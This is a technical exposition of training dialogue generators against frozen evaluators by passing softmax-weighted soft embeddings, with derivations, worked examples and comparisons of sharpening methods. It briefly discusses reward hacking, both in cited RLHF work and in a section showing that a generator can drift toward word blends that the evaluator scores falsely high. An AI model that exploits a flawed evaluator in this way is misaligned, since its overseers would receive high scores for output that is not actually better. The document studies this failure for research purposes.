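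A classifier's probability *s* also varies from reply to reply. If its average equals the base rate *b*, the average of s(1 − s) is b(1 − b) minus the variance of *s*, so the figures in the table are upper limits. The better a classifier separates good replies from bad ones, the more widely its probabilities spread and the further its average s(1 − s) falls below the limit. A classifier that can barely tell them apart nearly reaches the limit, because its probabilities stay near the base rate.

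However, s(1 − s) is only one factor in the chain rule. The generator's gradient also depends on how strongly the logit responds to the words of the reply. The classifier for "interesting" was useless without the hand-crafted features, which pass no gradient to the generator. Any gradient from this classifier may therefore have little to do with what people find interesting.

### Logarithms, ceilings and other ways to add up the score

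Saturation also affects very bad replies. A reply with a 0.01 probability of being on topic needs the most correction but gets hardly any. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had this problem when training a generator to fool a second network that separates real data from generated data. Early in training, the second network rejected the generator's poor samples with high confidence, and the loss became nearly flat. They fixed this by training the generator to maximise the logarithm of the probability that a sample is real. Yi and colleagues' first stage also reduces the problem, because the generator already writes passable replies when training with the evaluator begins.

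Taking logarithms also changes how the qualities combine. A reply with "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 has an evaluator score of 2.8, the same as a reply with 0.7 on all four. If the four judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are "yes" is 7% for the first reply and 24% for the second. A sum of logarithms ranks replies by this chance, so it would rank the second higher. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the logarithm as the right choice when the goal is a reply that is good in every respect. It also warns that adding raw rewards lets strength in one property make up for weakness in another.

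For the Alexa Prize evaluator, however, using logarithms would make "interesting" supply 45% of the gradient from the start, as the table shows. This weighting would amplify noise with a weak classifier, though it would be right with an accurate one.

In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) backpropagated a sum of log-probabilities into a speech generator. With only a speech-recognition reward, the word error rate for English fell from 4.26% to 2.57%. Adding rewards for other properties of the voice made emotional expression easier to control, but the speech was somewhat less clear than with the speech-recognition reward alone, with an error rate of 3.43%.

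Present-day reward models, such as those differentiated in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026), output a score with no upper limit, so they do not saturate in this way. Some developers reintroduce saturation on purpose. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract the score of a reference reply and pass the difference through the same S-shaped function as above. Learning starts near the middle of the curve, where the slope is steepest, and slows at high scores, which they found easier to exploit. The sum of four probabilities has a similar ceiling, but its classifiers start at different points on the curve, with only "on topic" near the middle.

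### The reference's words or the generator's own

Yi and colleagues do not state which words the decoder received as input while the evaluator scored its output. Their equation uses the same probabilities and length for both terms, which suggests teacher forcing, because the cross-entropy term needs one set of probabilities for each word of the reference reply. However, in the caption to their diagram, they describe the evaluator as scoring the "generator output", which could mean a reply that the decoder generated from its own previous words. Teacher forcing seems more likely, and it also takes less compute because one pass through the decoder serves both terms.

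Under teacher forcing, the generator predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference reply, so the evaluator scores a series of separate guesses. Suppose the reference is "I love jazz", but the generator would have replied "Do you play?" Its most probable first word is "Do". Given "I" from the reference, its most probable next word is "like", and given "I love", it is "music". The evaluator receives roughly "Do like music", which the generator would never write in use. A low comprehensibility score would then result from the training method. The generator also cannot learn to choose an opening word that makes a better ending possible, because the later inputs are fixed. It cannot learn to write longer or shorter replies either, because the length is always that of the reference.

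If the decoder instead continues from its own words, the evaluator scores text much closer to what a user would receive. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) did this for a system that rewrites sentences in another style. Each soft word went both to the scorer and back into the decoder, so the gradient for a later word could also adjust the earlier ones. But the system could now control the length of its output, and the scorer, a language model, gave short sentences better scores. Yang and colleagues had to divide the loss by length and force each output to be as long as its input.

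The choice matters because of exposure bias. *Professor Forcing* (2016) found that when a recurrent network runs on its own samples, its internal states drift away from those it has under teacher forcing. A generator that earns high evaluator scores when fed reference words may therefore score lower when fed its own. Scheduled sampling would be a compromise. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed feeding the decoder its own words more often as training goes on. Yi and colleagues do not mention using it.

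Scoring teacher-forced output can work. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues report doing this, and their fine-tuning improved BLEU by up to 0.58 points. But their scorer was BERTScore, which matches each predicted word to the most similar word in the reference, so separate guesses can score well if each is close to the right word. A conversation evaluator has no reference and must assess whether the reply makes sense as a whole, which makes it more vulnerable to mixtures like "Do like music".

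## Replacing argmax with a softmax-weighted embedding lookup

Yi and colleagues replace argmax by giving the evaluator a soft embedding, which is the average of all the word embeddings weighted by the generator's softmax probabilities. The soft embedding changes smoothly with those probabilities.

### A lookup is a matrix multiplication

An ordinary embedding lookup is equivalent to a matrix multiplication. The embeddings are the columns of a matrix E, which has D rows (the length of an embedding) and |V| columns (the vocabulary size). The chosen word is represented by a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying E by this vector returns the word's column, because every other column is multiplied by 0. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the input layer of present-day language models in the same way. In practice,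 programs copy the column instead of doing the multiplication.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words with two-number embeddings: "good" is (1, 0), "bad" is (−1, 0), "movie" is (0, 1) and "the" is (0, 0). The one-hot vector for "good" is (1, 0, 0, 0), and multiplying E by it gives (1, 0), as it should. Now replace the one-hot vector with the generator's softmax output, say 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The same multiplication gives the soft embedding ē:

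ē = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (0, 0) = (0.3, 0.2)

For a whole reply, the softmax outputs form a matrix with one column per position, and the sizes work out as

(D × |V|) · (|V| × length) = D × length

With embeddings of 300 numbers, a vocabulary of 30,000 words and a reply of 23 words, multiplying the 300 × 30,000 embedding matrix by the 30,000 × 23 matrix of softmax weights gives a 300 × 23 matrix. An ordinary lookup produces a matrix of the same size, so the rest of the evaluator needs no changes.

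Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) point out in *Soft Teacher Forcing* that the soft embedding always lies within the convex hull of the word embeddings, which is the region they enclose. In the example, this region is the triangle with corners at "good", "bad" and "movie". But the soft embedding (0.3, 0.2) is not the embedding of any of the four words, and the evaluator never trained on such averages, which causes additional errors.

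### The gradient for each word

Every step from the generator's raw word scores, or logits, to the evaluator score is now differentiable, so the chain rule gives each logit's effect on the evaluator score. Let *s* be the evaluator score, f_v the logit of word *v*, and ∇s the gradient of *s* with respect to the soft embedding. Moving the soft embedding in the direction of ∇s raises *s* fastest.

Increasing the probability of a word *u* adds more of its embedding E_u to the average, so

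∂s/∂p_u = E_u · ∇s

The softmax ties the probabilities together. Raising the logit of *v* raises the probability of *v* and lowers all the others:

∂p_u/∂f_v = p_u (1[u = v] − p_v)

Here 1[u = v] is 1 if *u* and *v* are the same word and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two derivatives and adding up over all words *u* gives

∂s/∂f_v = p_v E_v · ∇s − p_v Σ_u p_u E_u · ∇s

The sum of p_u E_u is the soft embedding ē, so this simplifies to

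∂s/∂f_v = p_v (E_v − ē) · ∇s

The vector E_v − ē points from the soft embedding ē to the word's own embedding. Training raises the word's logit if moving ē in that direction raises the score, and lowers the logit if it lowers the score. The evaluator has a separate ∇s for each position in the reply, because a word that helps in one place can hurt in another.

In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for a current language model and a frozen reward model, except that they calculate ∇s at the embedding of a word the language model sampled rather than at the soft embedding.

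The factor p_v limits how much the generator can learn from the evaluator. If the vocabulary also contained a much better word to which the generator gave a probability of only 0.001, the gradient on that word's logit would be tiny, however much the word would raise the evaluator's score. With cross-entropy, the same logit would get a push of 0.999 if the word were the reference. The evaluator term therefore helps the generator choose among words it already considers plausible, but does little to introduce new ones.

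The gradient also shrinks when the generator assigns nearly all the probability to one word. The soft embedding ē is then close to that word's embedding, so E_v − ē is near zero for that word. The other words' embeddings still differ from ē, but their probabilities are near zero. The evaluator therefore has the most influence at positions where several words have substantial probability.

### A worked example

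Take the same four words and probabilities, and let the evaluator score depend on the two numbers of the soft embedding, e₁ and e₂, as follows:

s = sigmoid(2e₁ + e₂), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

At ē = (0.3, 0.2), the sum in brackets is 0.8 and the score is 0.690. The slope of the sigmoid there is 0.690 × 0.310, or 0.214, so ∇s is 0.214 × (2, 1), or (0.428, 0.214). For "good", E_v − ē is (0.7, −0.2), and the gradient is

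0.5 × (0.7 × 0.428 − 0.2 × 0.214) = 0.128

The same calculation gives −0.120 for "bad", 0.009 for "movie" and −0.017 for "the". The four gradients add up to zero, apart from rounding, because raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Raising the logit for "good" by 0.1 increases its probability from 0.500 to 0.525 and the evaluator score from 0.690 to 0.703, close to the predicted rise of 0.0128.

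The evaluator does not penalize "the", whose embedding is (0, 0), but the word's logit still falls because its gradient depends on how its embedding compares with the current average, which is already better. For the same reason, the logit of "movie" rises only slightly, although its own embedding would raise the score above 0.5. An update on the evaluator score alone would slightly lower the probability of "movie", because the logit of "good" rises much faster.

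### Adding the cross-entropy update

If the reference word is "movie", gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes the logit for "movie" by 1 − p_v and every other logit by −p_v, each multiplied by the learning rate. Before that multiplication, the changes are −0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.1. The combined update adds λ times the evaluator gradient.

| Word | Probability | Cross-entropy update | Evaluator gradient | Combined, λ = 1 | Combined, λ = 10 |
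|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.128 | −0.372 | 0.783 |
| bad | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.120 | −0.320 | −1.398 |
| movie (reference) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.009 | 0.809 | 0.886 |
| the | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.017 | −0.117 | −0.271 |

With λ = 1, the reference dominates, so the logit of "movie" rises and those of the other three words fall, although "good" falls less than it would under cross-entropy alone. With λ = 10, the logit of "good" rises too, even though the recorded reply used a different word. It switches from falling to rising at a λ of about 4, and above about 10.9 it rises faster than the logit of "movie".

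If each logit moves by a tenth of the amount in the table, the probability of "good" falls from 0.500 to 0.486 with λ = 1 and rises to 0.525 with λ = 10. The probability of "movie" rises from 0.200 to 0.219 with λ = 1 and to 0.212 with λ = 10. The evaluator score stays at 0.690 with λ = 1 and rises to 0.716 with λ = 10.

However, looking at one training example overstates the influence of the reference. Other recorded replies to similar contexts use other words, and by the time fine-tuning starts, the generator's probabilities should roughly match how often each word occurs. If the recorded word is "good" in 50% of cases, "bad" in 20%, "movie" in 20% and "the" in 10%, the cross-entropy updates cancel out on average. The evaluator's push does not, so the probabilities drift until the two are in balance:

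r_v − p_v + λ p_v (E_v − ē) · ∇s = 0

Here r_v is the share of recorded replies that use word *v*. Solving this for the four words gives "good" a probability of 0.60 with λ = 1 and 0.83 with λ = 10. At the larger weight, "movie" has a probability of 0.10 and "bad" 0.03. Even a small weight therefore shifts the generator away from the recorded frequencies, and a weight of 10 can largely override them. How far a real generator shifts depends on the slope of its evaluator, which this example assumes.

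The table also simplifies training by treating each logit as if it could be adjusted independently. In a real network, all the logits depend on shared parameters, so an update at one position also changes the logits at other positions. To test how much this matters, Hu and colleagues took 100 batches of replies and used independent logits to predict how much more one kind of update would raise the reward than another. They then estimated the same difference from the actual parameter changes. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.59, so the simple calculation is a useful but rough guide.

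They also found evidence that these gradients contain information about individual words. They used the gradients to weight each word of a sampled reply during training. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the trained model won 49.6% of comparisons, against 37.4% when every word counted equally and 32.6% when they shuffled the weights among the words of each reply. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and received real words, so the result may not carry over to a small evaluator that receives averaged word embeddings.

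The recent paper *∇-Reasoner* also uses a combined update, but applies it while a model is generating text. It adjusts the logits of an answer with gradients from the language model's own likelihood and from a reward model. Like cross-entropy here, the likelihood keeps the text close to what the generator would normally write.

### The vocabularies must match

Multiplying the embedding matrix by the softmax output works only if column *v* of the matrix and entry *v* of the output stand for the same word. The matrix must also be the evaluator's own. Yi and colleagues started their generator from random embeddings and their evaluator from FastText's ready-made word vectors, so the two models represent the same word by different vectors, and the generator's vectors would be meaningless as input to the evaluator.

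A mismatch can be hard to notice because the matrix sizes may still fit. If the columns for "good" and "bad" were swapped in the example, the program would run normally, but the gradient for "good" would be −0.192 instead of 0.128, and training would make the generator worse. Yi and colleagues do not describe how they aligned the two vocabularies. Aligning whole-word vocabularies is fairly easy, because a developer can select the evaluator's columns for the generator's 30,000 words and put them in the generator's order.

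The lookup is harder with present-day language models, whose tokens are often fragments of words. One model may treat "chess" as a single token while another splits it into "ch" and "ess", so no single column of the second model's embedding matrix corresponds to the word. The simplest solution is to choose an evaluator from the same model family as the generator. Hu and colleagues paired Qwen generators with a reward model built on Qwen, and Llama generators with one built on Llama. They still had to check that the token numbers and special tokens agreed. They also had to match up positions in the text, because the two models wrap a conversation in different formatting.

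Tejaswi and colleagues tried a cruder solution for models that share only part of their vocabulary. They gave every token without a counterpart an embedding of zero. Their generator shared 45% of its tokens with one reward model and 55% with another, and passing soft embeddings to the reward model still helped. With the second reward model, the best of four answers had an average reward of 5.95 on one benchmark, compared with 5.34 when they generated the answers without gradients. They used the same reward model to guide and score the answers, so these figures do not show that people would prefer the guided answers.

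Tejaswi and colleagues write that the unmatched tokens receive no gradient, which is true of their probabilities but not of their logits. With E_v = 0, the gradient with respect to the logit is −p_v ē · ∇s, which is usually not zero. In the worked example, "The" has a zero embedding and its logit falls. A zero embedding makes the evaluator treat every unmatched token as the same artificial word, which may be better or worse than the average, so it is not a neutral choice.

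### Features that stay fixed

The soft embeddings replace only the words of the reply, while the context and the hand-crafted features stay fixed. Keeping the context fixed is correct because the user's earlier words do not depend on the new reply, but most of the features do, including the reply's dialogue act, its length and the names it shares with the user's utterance.

Suppose the features describe the reply "I like chess", which is a statement. If training moves the generator towards "Do you play chess?", the evaluator receives embeddings that resemble a question but a feature that still indicates a statement. The evaluator might have scored the question higher, since questions give users a natural way to continue, but no gradient reflects this. Similarly, the generator gets no credit through the name-overlap feature for repeating the name of a player the user just mentioned.

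Some features could carry a gradient, such as the similarity between the user's utterance and the reply. This is a smooth function of two sentence embeddings, so a developer could recompute it from the soft embeddings. Dialogue acts come from another model, which would also have to accept soft embeddings. An evaluator that takes only the text as input, as most reward models do, has no separate features to make differentiable.

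### The cost of the longer gradient path

Even when the evaluator is frozen, the gradient must pass back through its feedforward layers and sentence encoder to reach the soft embeddings. The developer therefore needs full access to the evaluator's internals, and the program must keep every layer's intermediate results in memory until the backward pass. Scoring a finished reply requires only a forward pass, while training the generator also requires a backward pass to the inputs, which takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass.

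The lookup takes relatively little compute. For Yi and colleagues' vocabulary and a 23-word reply, it takes about 207 million multiplications if the embeddings have 300 numbers. A modern system with 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary and embeddings of 4,096 numbers might need about 300 billion for a 500-token reply, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs about 4 trillion to process the same reply. Storing the probabilities takes more memory than storing a list of words, about 300 megabytes for that reply at four bytes per probability. Hu and colleagues avoid handling all the probabilities at once by processing the vocabulary in blocks of 8,192 tokens.

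The total compute depends on how often the gradient is needed. Hu and colleagues run one backward pass through the reward model for each sampled reply, which added 5.7% to 9.1% to total GPU time. The increase is small partly because they keep the two models separate during the update. They compute the reward model's gradient first, store a few numbers from it and free the memory before training the generator. Generating the replies also takes a lot of GPU time, so the extra pass adds proportionally less.

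Tejaswi and colleagues run several reward-model passes at each stage of writing a reply. Training on these replies raised the reward faster per step than a policy-gradient method did, but took less wall-clock time in only one of four settings. Computational demands may explain why Yi and colleagues used smaller batches for fine-tuning, though they give no reason for the change.

### Feeding soft embeddings back into the decoder

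The gradient's path is even longer if the decoder also takes soft embeddings as input, as it did in Yang and colleagues' system for rewriting sentences. The soft embedding at each position then affects the probabilities at all later positions, so calculating the full gradient requires backpropagating through every decoding step as well as the evaluator.

With teacher forcing, a Transformer has all the decoder's inputs in advance, so it can compute the probabilities for every position in one parallel pass. Fahes and colleagues compare this with producing soft embeddings one after another, which takes n + 1 passes for n positions and requires storing all the intermediate results. The difference is smaller for Yi and colleagues' generator, because a recurrent decoder processes words one at a time in either case.

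Memory has been a serious limit in practice. According to Butt and colleagues, one earlier method for training language models to reason without words was limited to six steps because it backpropagated through every step. That method fed back the network's internal vectors rather than averages of word embeddings, but the chain of steps is the same. The average chatbot reply in the Alexa Prize data is nearly four times as long. A chain of that length is manageable with a small recurrent network but takes a lot of memory with a large language model.

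The longer chain may also work less well. Fahes and colleagues mixed soft embeddings into the input of language models while fine-tuning them on mathematics problems. One parallel pass gave better results than repeated passes in which soft embeddings produced further soft embeddings. They suspect that repeated passes move the model's inputs too far from those in its original training. They did not use an evaluator, so this is only indirect evidence about conversation, but it favours the single pass, which takes less computation.

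*GRADE* (Nel, 2025) trains language models on a reward by backpropagating through the entire generation process, despite the extra computation. It uses Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable way to draw a nearly one-hot random sample, so each input is closer to a single word's embedding than a plain average would be.

### Earlier and later uses in dialogue

Researchers had connected response generators to scoring networks in this way before 2019. In *Neural Response Generation via GAN with an Approximate Embedding Layer*, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained a generator against a scoring network that learned to tell generated replies from human ones. The approximate embedding layer replaced the discrete choice of a word. Their generator's replies were much more diverse and slightly more relevant than those of earlier generators, in both Mandarin and English. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational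 Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) also passed the scoring network's gradient back to a response generator instead of using a standard policy gradient.

In both cases, the judging network learned to recognise human replies, whereas Yi and colleagues' evaluator learned from people's ratings.

Later dialogue systems used the construction for tasks other than writing the next reply. *Unsupervised Abstractive Dialogue Summarization for Tete-a-Tetes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns to summarise conversations between customers and agents without example summaries. The system encodes its own summary and compares the result with the original utterances. It passes the summary to the encoder as softmax probabilities instead of words. Before computing these probabilities, it divides the logits by a temperature between 0 and 1, which concentrates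 the probabilities on the most likely words.

Sreedhar, Ni and Reddy (2020), in *Learning Improvised Chatbots from Adversarial Modifications of Natural Language Feedback*, used soft sentences to produce training data. When a chatbot gives a poor reply, a user might write "you could say hey, i'm 30", which contains a good reply but is not one itself. Their generator rewrites such feedback as a natural reply, and a second network takes the generator's softmax output and classifies it as feedback or conversation. Unlike Yi and colleagues' evaluator, this network trains alongside the generator. A strong chatbot picked the right reply from 20 candidates 69.9% of the time. Adding the rewritten replies to its training data raised this to 76.0%, while adding the unedited feedback lowered it to 68.5%. The rewriting therefore helped, but Sreedhar and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came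 from the soft sentences.

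## The gap between averaged embeddings and real words

Yi and colleagues trained their evaluator on real words, but during fine-tuning it receives soft embeddings, which usually match no word in the vocabulary. The evaluator still scores these embeddings, though nothing in its training makes the scores reliable. If a blend of words scores higher than any of the words in it, fine-tuning will move the generator towards the blend.

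### A reward for indecision

Suppose two words have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the evaluator gives an embedding **e** the score exp(−|**e**|²), where |**e**| is its distance from the origin. Both words are at a distance of 1, so each scores 0.37. If the generator gives each word a probability of 0.5, the soft embedding is (0, 0), which scores 1.0. Training against this evaluator therefore pushes the generator towards an even split, even though whichever word it outputs will score only 0.37.

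The cross-entropy loss only partly prevents this. Suppose the first word appears in 90% of the recorded replies and the second in 10%. Cross-entropy alone would give the words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Adding the evaluator term changes these to 0.65 and 0.35 with an evaluator weight of 1, and to 0.52 and 0.48 with the weight of 10 that Yi and colleagues used. The evaluator score of the soft embedding rises from 0.53 without the term to 0.91 with a weight of 1 and 1.00 with a weight of 10. If the chatbot always picks the most probable word, users notice no difference, because it still picks the first. If it samples from the probabilities, the second word appears almost half the time with a weight of 10.

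The gap comes from the evaluator's curvature. If the score were a linear function of the embedding, the score of the average would equal the average score of the words, and the soft embedding would do no harm. Here the score peaks between the two words, so the blend scores too high. If the score dipped between them, the blend would score too low, and training would push the generator to commit to one word even if both were equally good. Hu and colleagues derive a similar result for present-day reward models, whose gradient gives the exact advantage of one word over another only if the reward is linear around the scored reply.

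A frozen evaluator can't learn to reject blends of word embeddings, so a blend with a falsely high score remains a target throughout training. A judging network that keeps learning alongside the generator can instead learn to reject any input that isn't a definite word, which makes its task too easy (*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation*, 2022).

### Vocabulary error and approximation error

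Tejaswi and colleagues define two errors that arise when a reward model's gradient has to reach a generator. The vocabulary error is the distance from the soft embedding ē to the nearest real word:

D = minₖ |ē − Eₖ|

The approximation error arises when the evaluator scores a hard token but the gradient is computed as if the input had been the soft embedding. It is the distance between the two:

A = |e_hard − ē|

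Passing the soft embedding to the evaluator eliminates the approximation error (A) but usually leaves some vocabulary error (D). Passing the hard token eliminates the vocabulary error but leaves some approximation error.

The earlier four-word vocabulary gives an example of D and A. The words were "good" at (1, 0), "bad" at (−1, 0), "movie" at (0, 1) and "the" at (0, 0), with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the soft embedding was (0.3, 0.2). The nearest word is "the", so D is its distance from the soft embedding, 0.36. If the hard token is "good", A is 0.73.

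The nearest word in this example is also the least probable, so a small vocabulary error doesn't guarantee a meaningful score. If the two-word example had a third word at (0, 0), the even split would have no vocabulary error, and the generator would get credit for a word it never writes.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), which studies language models that reason with soft embeddings instead of words, argues more optimistically that a weighted sum of word embeddings stays within the model's original input space, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. But the score is wrong for the even split, which is also a weighted sum of word embeddings.

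Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, found that training can be very sensitive to how widely the weight is spread across words. They used reinforcement learning to train language models that reason with soft embeddings, each averaging the embeddings of at most five words. Training collapsed when they raised the Gumbel-softmax temperature, which controls how evenly the weight is spread, from 0.1 to 0.25. It also collapsed when they stopped discarding words outside the top 95% of probability. They attribute both failures to inputs outside the embedding space the models learned in pretraining. The models took their own soft embeddings as input, with no learned evaluator, so this is only indirect evidence about evaluators.

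### Sharpening the average

The simplest remedy is to lower the softmax temperature *T*, which concentrates the weight on the most probable words:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax. *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (2017) uses the same function with α in place of 1/*T*, and notes that the average approaches the embedding of the highest-scoring word as α grows. In the four-word example, lowering *T* to 0.5 raises the weight of "good" from 0.50 to 0.74. This moves the soft embedding to (0.62, 0.12) and makes "good" its nearest word.

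However, sharper weights shrink the gradient almost to zero, which is nearly the same problem as with argmax. At a temperature of 0.1, "good" has 99.98% of the weight, and the gradient on its raw score falls from 0.128 to 0.0006. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, also points out that a softmax never produces exact zeros at any temperature, so every word in the vocabulary still contributes a little.

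Top-k softmax removes most words completely. It keeps the *k* words with the highest raw scores and applies the softmax to those alone:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), where *j* runs over the top *k* words

López Zorrilla and colleagues tested this method on 1,000 random inputs to their dialogue generator. They checked how often the word nearest to the soft embedding was the one the generator had chosen.

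| Words in the average | Nearest word correct, all words | Nearest word correct, ignoring repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 97% |
| 3 | 83% | 69% |
| 4 | 74% | 60% |

The soft embedding of two words lies on the line between them, closer to the more probable one, so the nearest word can be wrong only if a third word lies near that line. Averages of three or four words can land nearest to a wrong word in more ways. The method seems to recover common words more easily than rare ones, since the figures are lower without repetitions. López Zorrilla and colleagues trained their generator with *k* = 2, while Yi and colleagues averaged over all 30,000 words and did not report this test.

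The evaluator can give the wrong score even when the nearest word is right, so a 98% result on the nearest-word test doesn't guarantee accurate scores. In the two-word example, a split of 55% to 45% passes the test, but the evaluator wrongly gives it 0.99.

Top-*k* softmax also gives no gradient to words outside the top *k*, and the soft embedding jumps when one word replaces another in the top *k*. In the four-word example, "bad" and "movie" are tied for second place, so with *k* = 2, a tiny change in the raw scores can replace one with the other. The evaluator score is 0.70 with "bad" and 0.85 with "movie", and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

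Sparsemax lets the number of words vary. It finds the probability distribution closest to the raw scores:

p = argmin |p − f|², which gives pᵢ = max(fᵢ − t, 0)

The threshold *t* is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. For raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. But if the top raw score is at least 1 higher than the second, sparsemax puts all the weight on one word and the gradient is zero. Gaps that large are common in a generator trained with softmax, where a gap of 1 makes the top word only 2.7 times as probable as the second. If such a generator were switched to sparsemax, it would often get no gradient from the evaluator.

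None of these methods can break a tie. If two words have equal raw scores, they get equal weights at any temperature, with *k* = 2 and under sparsemax. The two-word evaluator pushes the generator towards such a tie.

### Gumbel-softmax: drawing a random word

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, break ties by adding random noise before the softmax:

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

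Each gᵢ is −log(−log *u*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the word with the highest log pᵢ + gᵢ is a random draw from the generator's probabilities. A low temperature τ gives that word nearly all the weight.

Suppose the two words are tied and their noise values are 0.9 and 0.2. With τ = 0.1, the weights are 0.999 and 0.001, and the evaluator score is 0.37, the correct value. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and the score is 0.89. One of the tied words gets a weight above 0.9 in 89% of random draws at τ = 0.1, but in only 20% at τ = 1.

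A low temperature makes the gradients noisier, so Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high τ and gradually lowering it to a small value above zero. In one of their tests, a network with 20 internal variables, each with ten options, predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. Gumbel-softmax had a loss of 59.0, compared with 61.8 for a straight-through estimator and 73.1 for policy gradient. Choosing among 30,000 words is a much larger problem, so these results may not carry over.

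López Zorrilla and colleagues object that Gumbel-softmax is random and still mixes every word in the vocabulary. At a temperature of 0.1, the mixing is usually slight, and the randomness can be useful because it lets the evaluator score words other than the generator's first choice.

### Straight-through: scoring a real word

The straight-through estimator avoids unfamiliar inputs by passing the evaluator

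e = ē + sg(e_hard − ē)

where sg, short for stop-gradient, means that differentiation treats the bracket as a constant. The two soft embeddings cancel out, so the evaluator scores the hard token, but the gradient flows through ē. The hard token can be the most probable word, as in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021), or a random sample, as in the work of Hu and colleagues. Jang and colleagues also describe a combined version, which takes the hard token from a Gumbel-softmax draw.

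The score is now correct, but the gradient can still be wrong. Suppose the generator gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Both words score 0.37, so the gradient should be zero. At the first word, however, the evaluator's score rises towards the origin. Extending that slope in a straight line gives the second word a score of 1.84, so the gradient shifts probability towards it. If the hard token is always the most probable word, the push towards equal probabilities is slightly stronger than with the soft embedding. If the token is sampled at random, pushes in opposite directions partly cancel out, and the average push is less than half as strong.

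Hu and colleagues limit the damage by using the gradient only to decide how much each word counts in a policy-gradient update. The reward for the whole reply determines whether its words become more or less probable, so a misleading gradient can emphasize the wrong words but cannot reverse the update. They also cap each word's weight, at four times the average in their main experiments. The method improved AlpacaEval results in all four settings, though one model's score rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%.

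### EntRGi: mixing by entropy

Tejaswi and colleagues combine soft embeddings and hard tokens in a method called EntRGi:

e = (1 − w) ē + w e_hard, with w = H/log K

The gradient still flows through ē. *K* is the vocabulary size and *H* is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is zero when one word has all the probability and log *K* when all words are equally likely. When the generator is confident, the soft embedding should be close to a real word, so EntRGi mostly uses the soft embedding. When many words are plausible, it mostly uses the hard token. The approximation error is *w* times that of straight-through, and the vocabulary error is at most (1 − *w*) times the distance between the hard token and the soft embedding.

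This method handles ties between two words poorly. In the models that Tejaswi and colleagues used, log *K* is about 11. An even split between two words has an entropy of 0.69, so the hard token's weight, *w*, is only 0.06. The input is then almost entirely the soft embedding, however far apart the words are. The hard token gets half the weight only when the entropy is as high as that of an even split among about 250 words.

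Setting *w* by the distance between the hard token and the soft embedding would respond to such ties. Tejaswi and colleagues tried this, and the average reward on one benchmark was 1.99, compared with 2.20 when they set *w* by entropy. They suspect that distances are harder to compare across words and sentences.

The table shows each method applied to the two-word example. The gradient is with respect to the first word's raw score, and a negative value pushes the generator towards an even split. Figures for methods that involve random draws are averages.

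| Input to the evaluator | Score at an even split | Score at 70:30 | Gradient at 70:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Soft embedding (or top-k with *k* = 2) | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.29 |
| Softmax temperature of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.45 |
| Softmax temperature of 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | −0.003 |
| Sparsemax | 1.00 | 0.49 | −0.83 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
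| Straight-through, most probable word | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.31 |
| Straight-through, sampled word | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.12 |
| EntRGi | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.28 |

A moderately lower temperature and sparsemax both strengthen the push towards indecision, because the evaluator is steeper where they place the averaged embedding. Gumbel-softmax at a low temperature comes closest to the correct score and gradient. A real evaluator has a different shape at every position in every reply, so this example shows what can go wrong but not how often.

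### Results in translation

Jauregi Unanue and colleagues compared three of these inputs when they fine-tuned translation models against a frozen BERTScore model. The table gives test-set BLEU scores, averaged over three runs. BLEU is a useful check because it was not the training objective.

| Training | German to English | Chinese to English | English to Turkish | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
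| No fine-tuning | 33.61 | 18.28 | 17.68 | 37.80 |
| Soft embeddings | 33.58 | 18.53 | 17.81 | 37.36 |
| Sparsemax | 33.39 | 18.09 | 17.52 | 37.70 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 33.97 | 18.39 | 18.26 | 37.96 |

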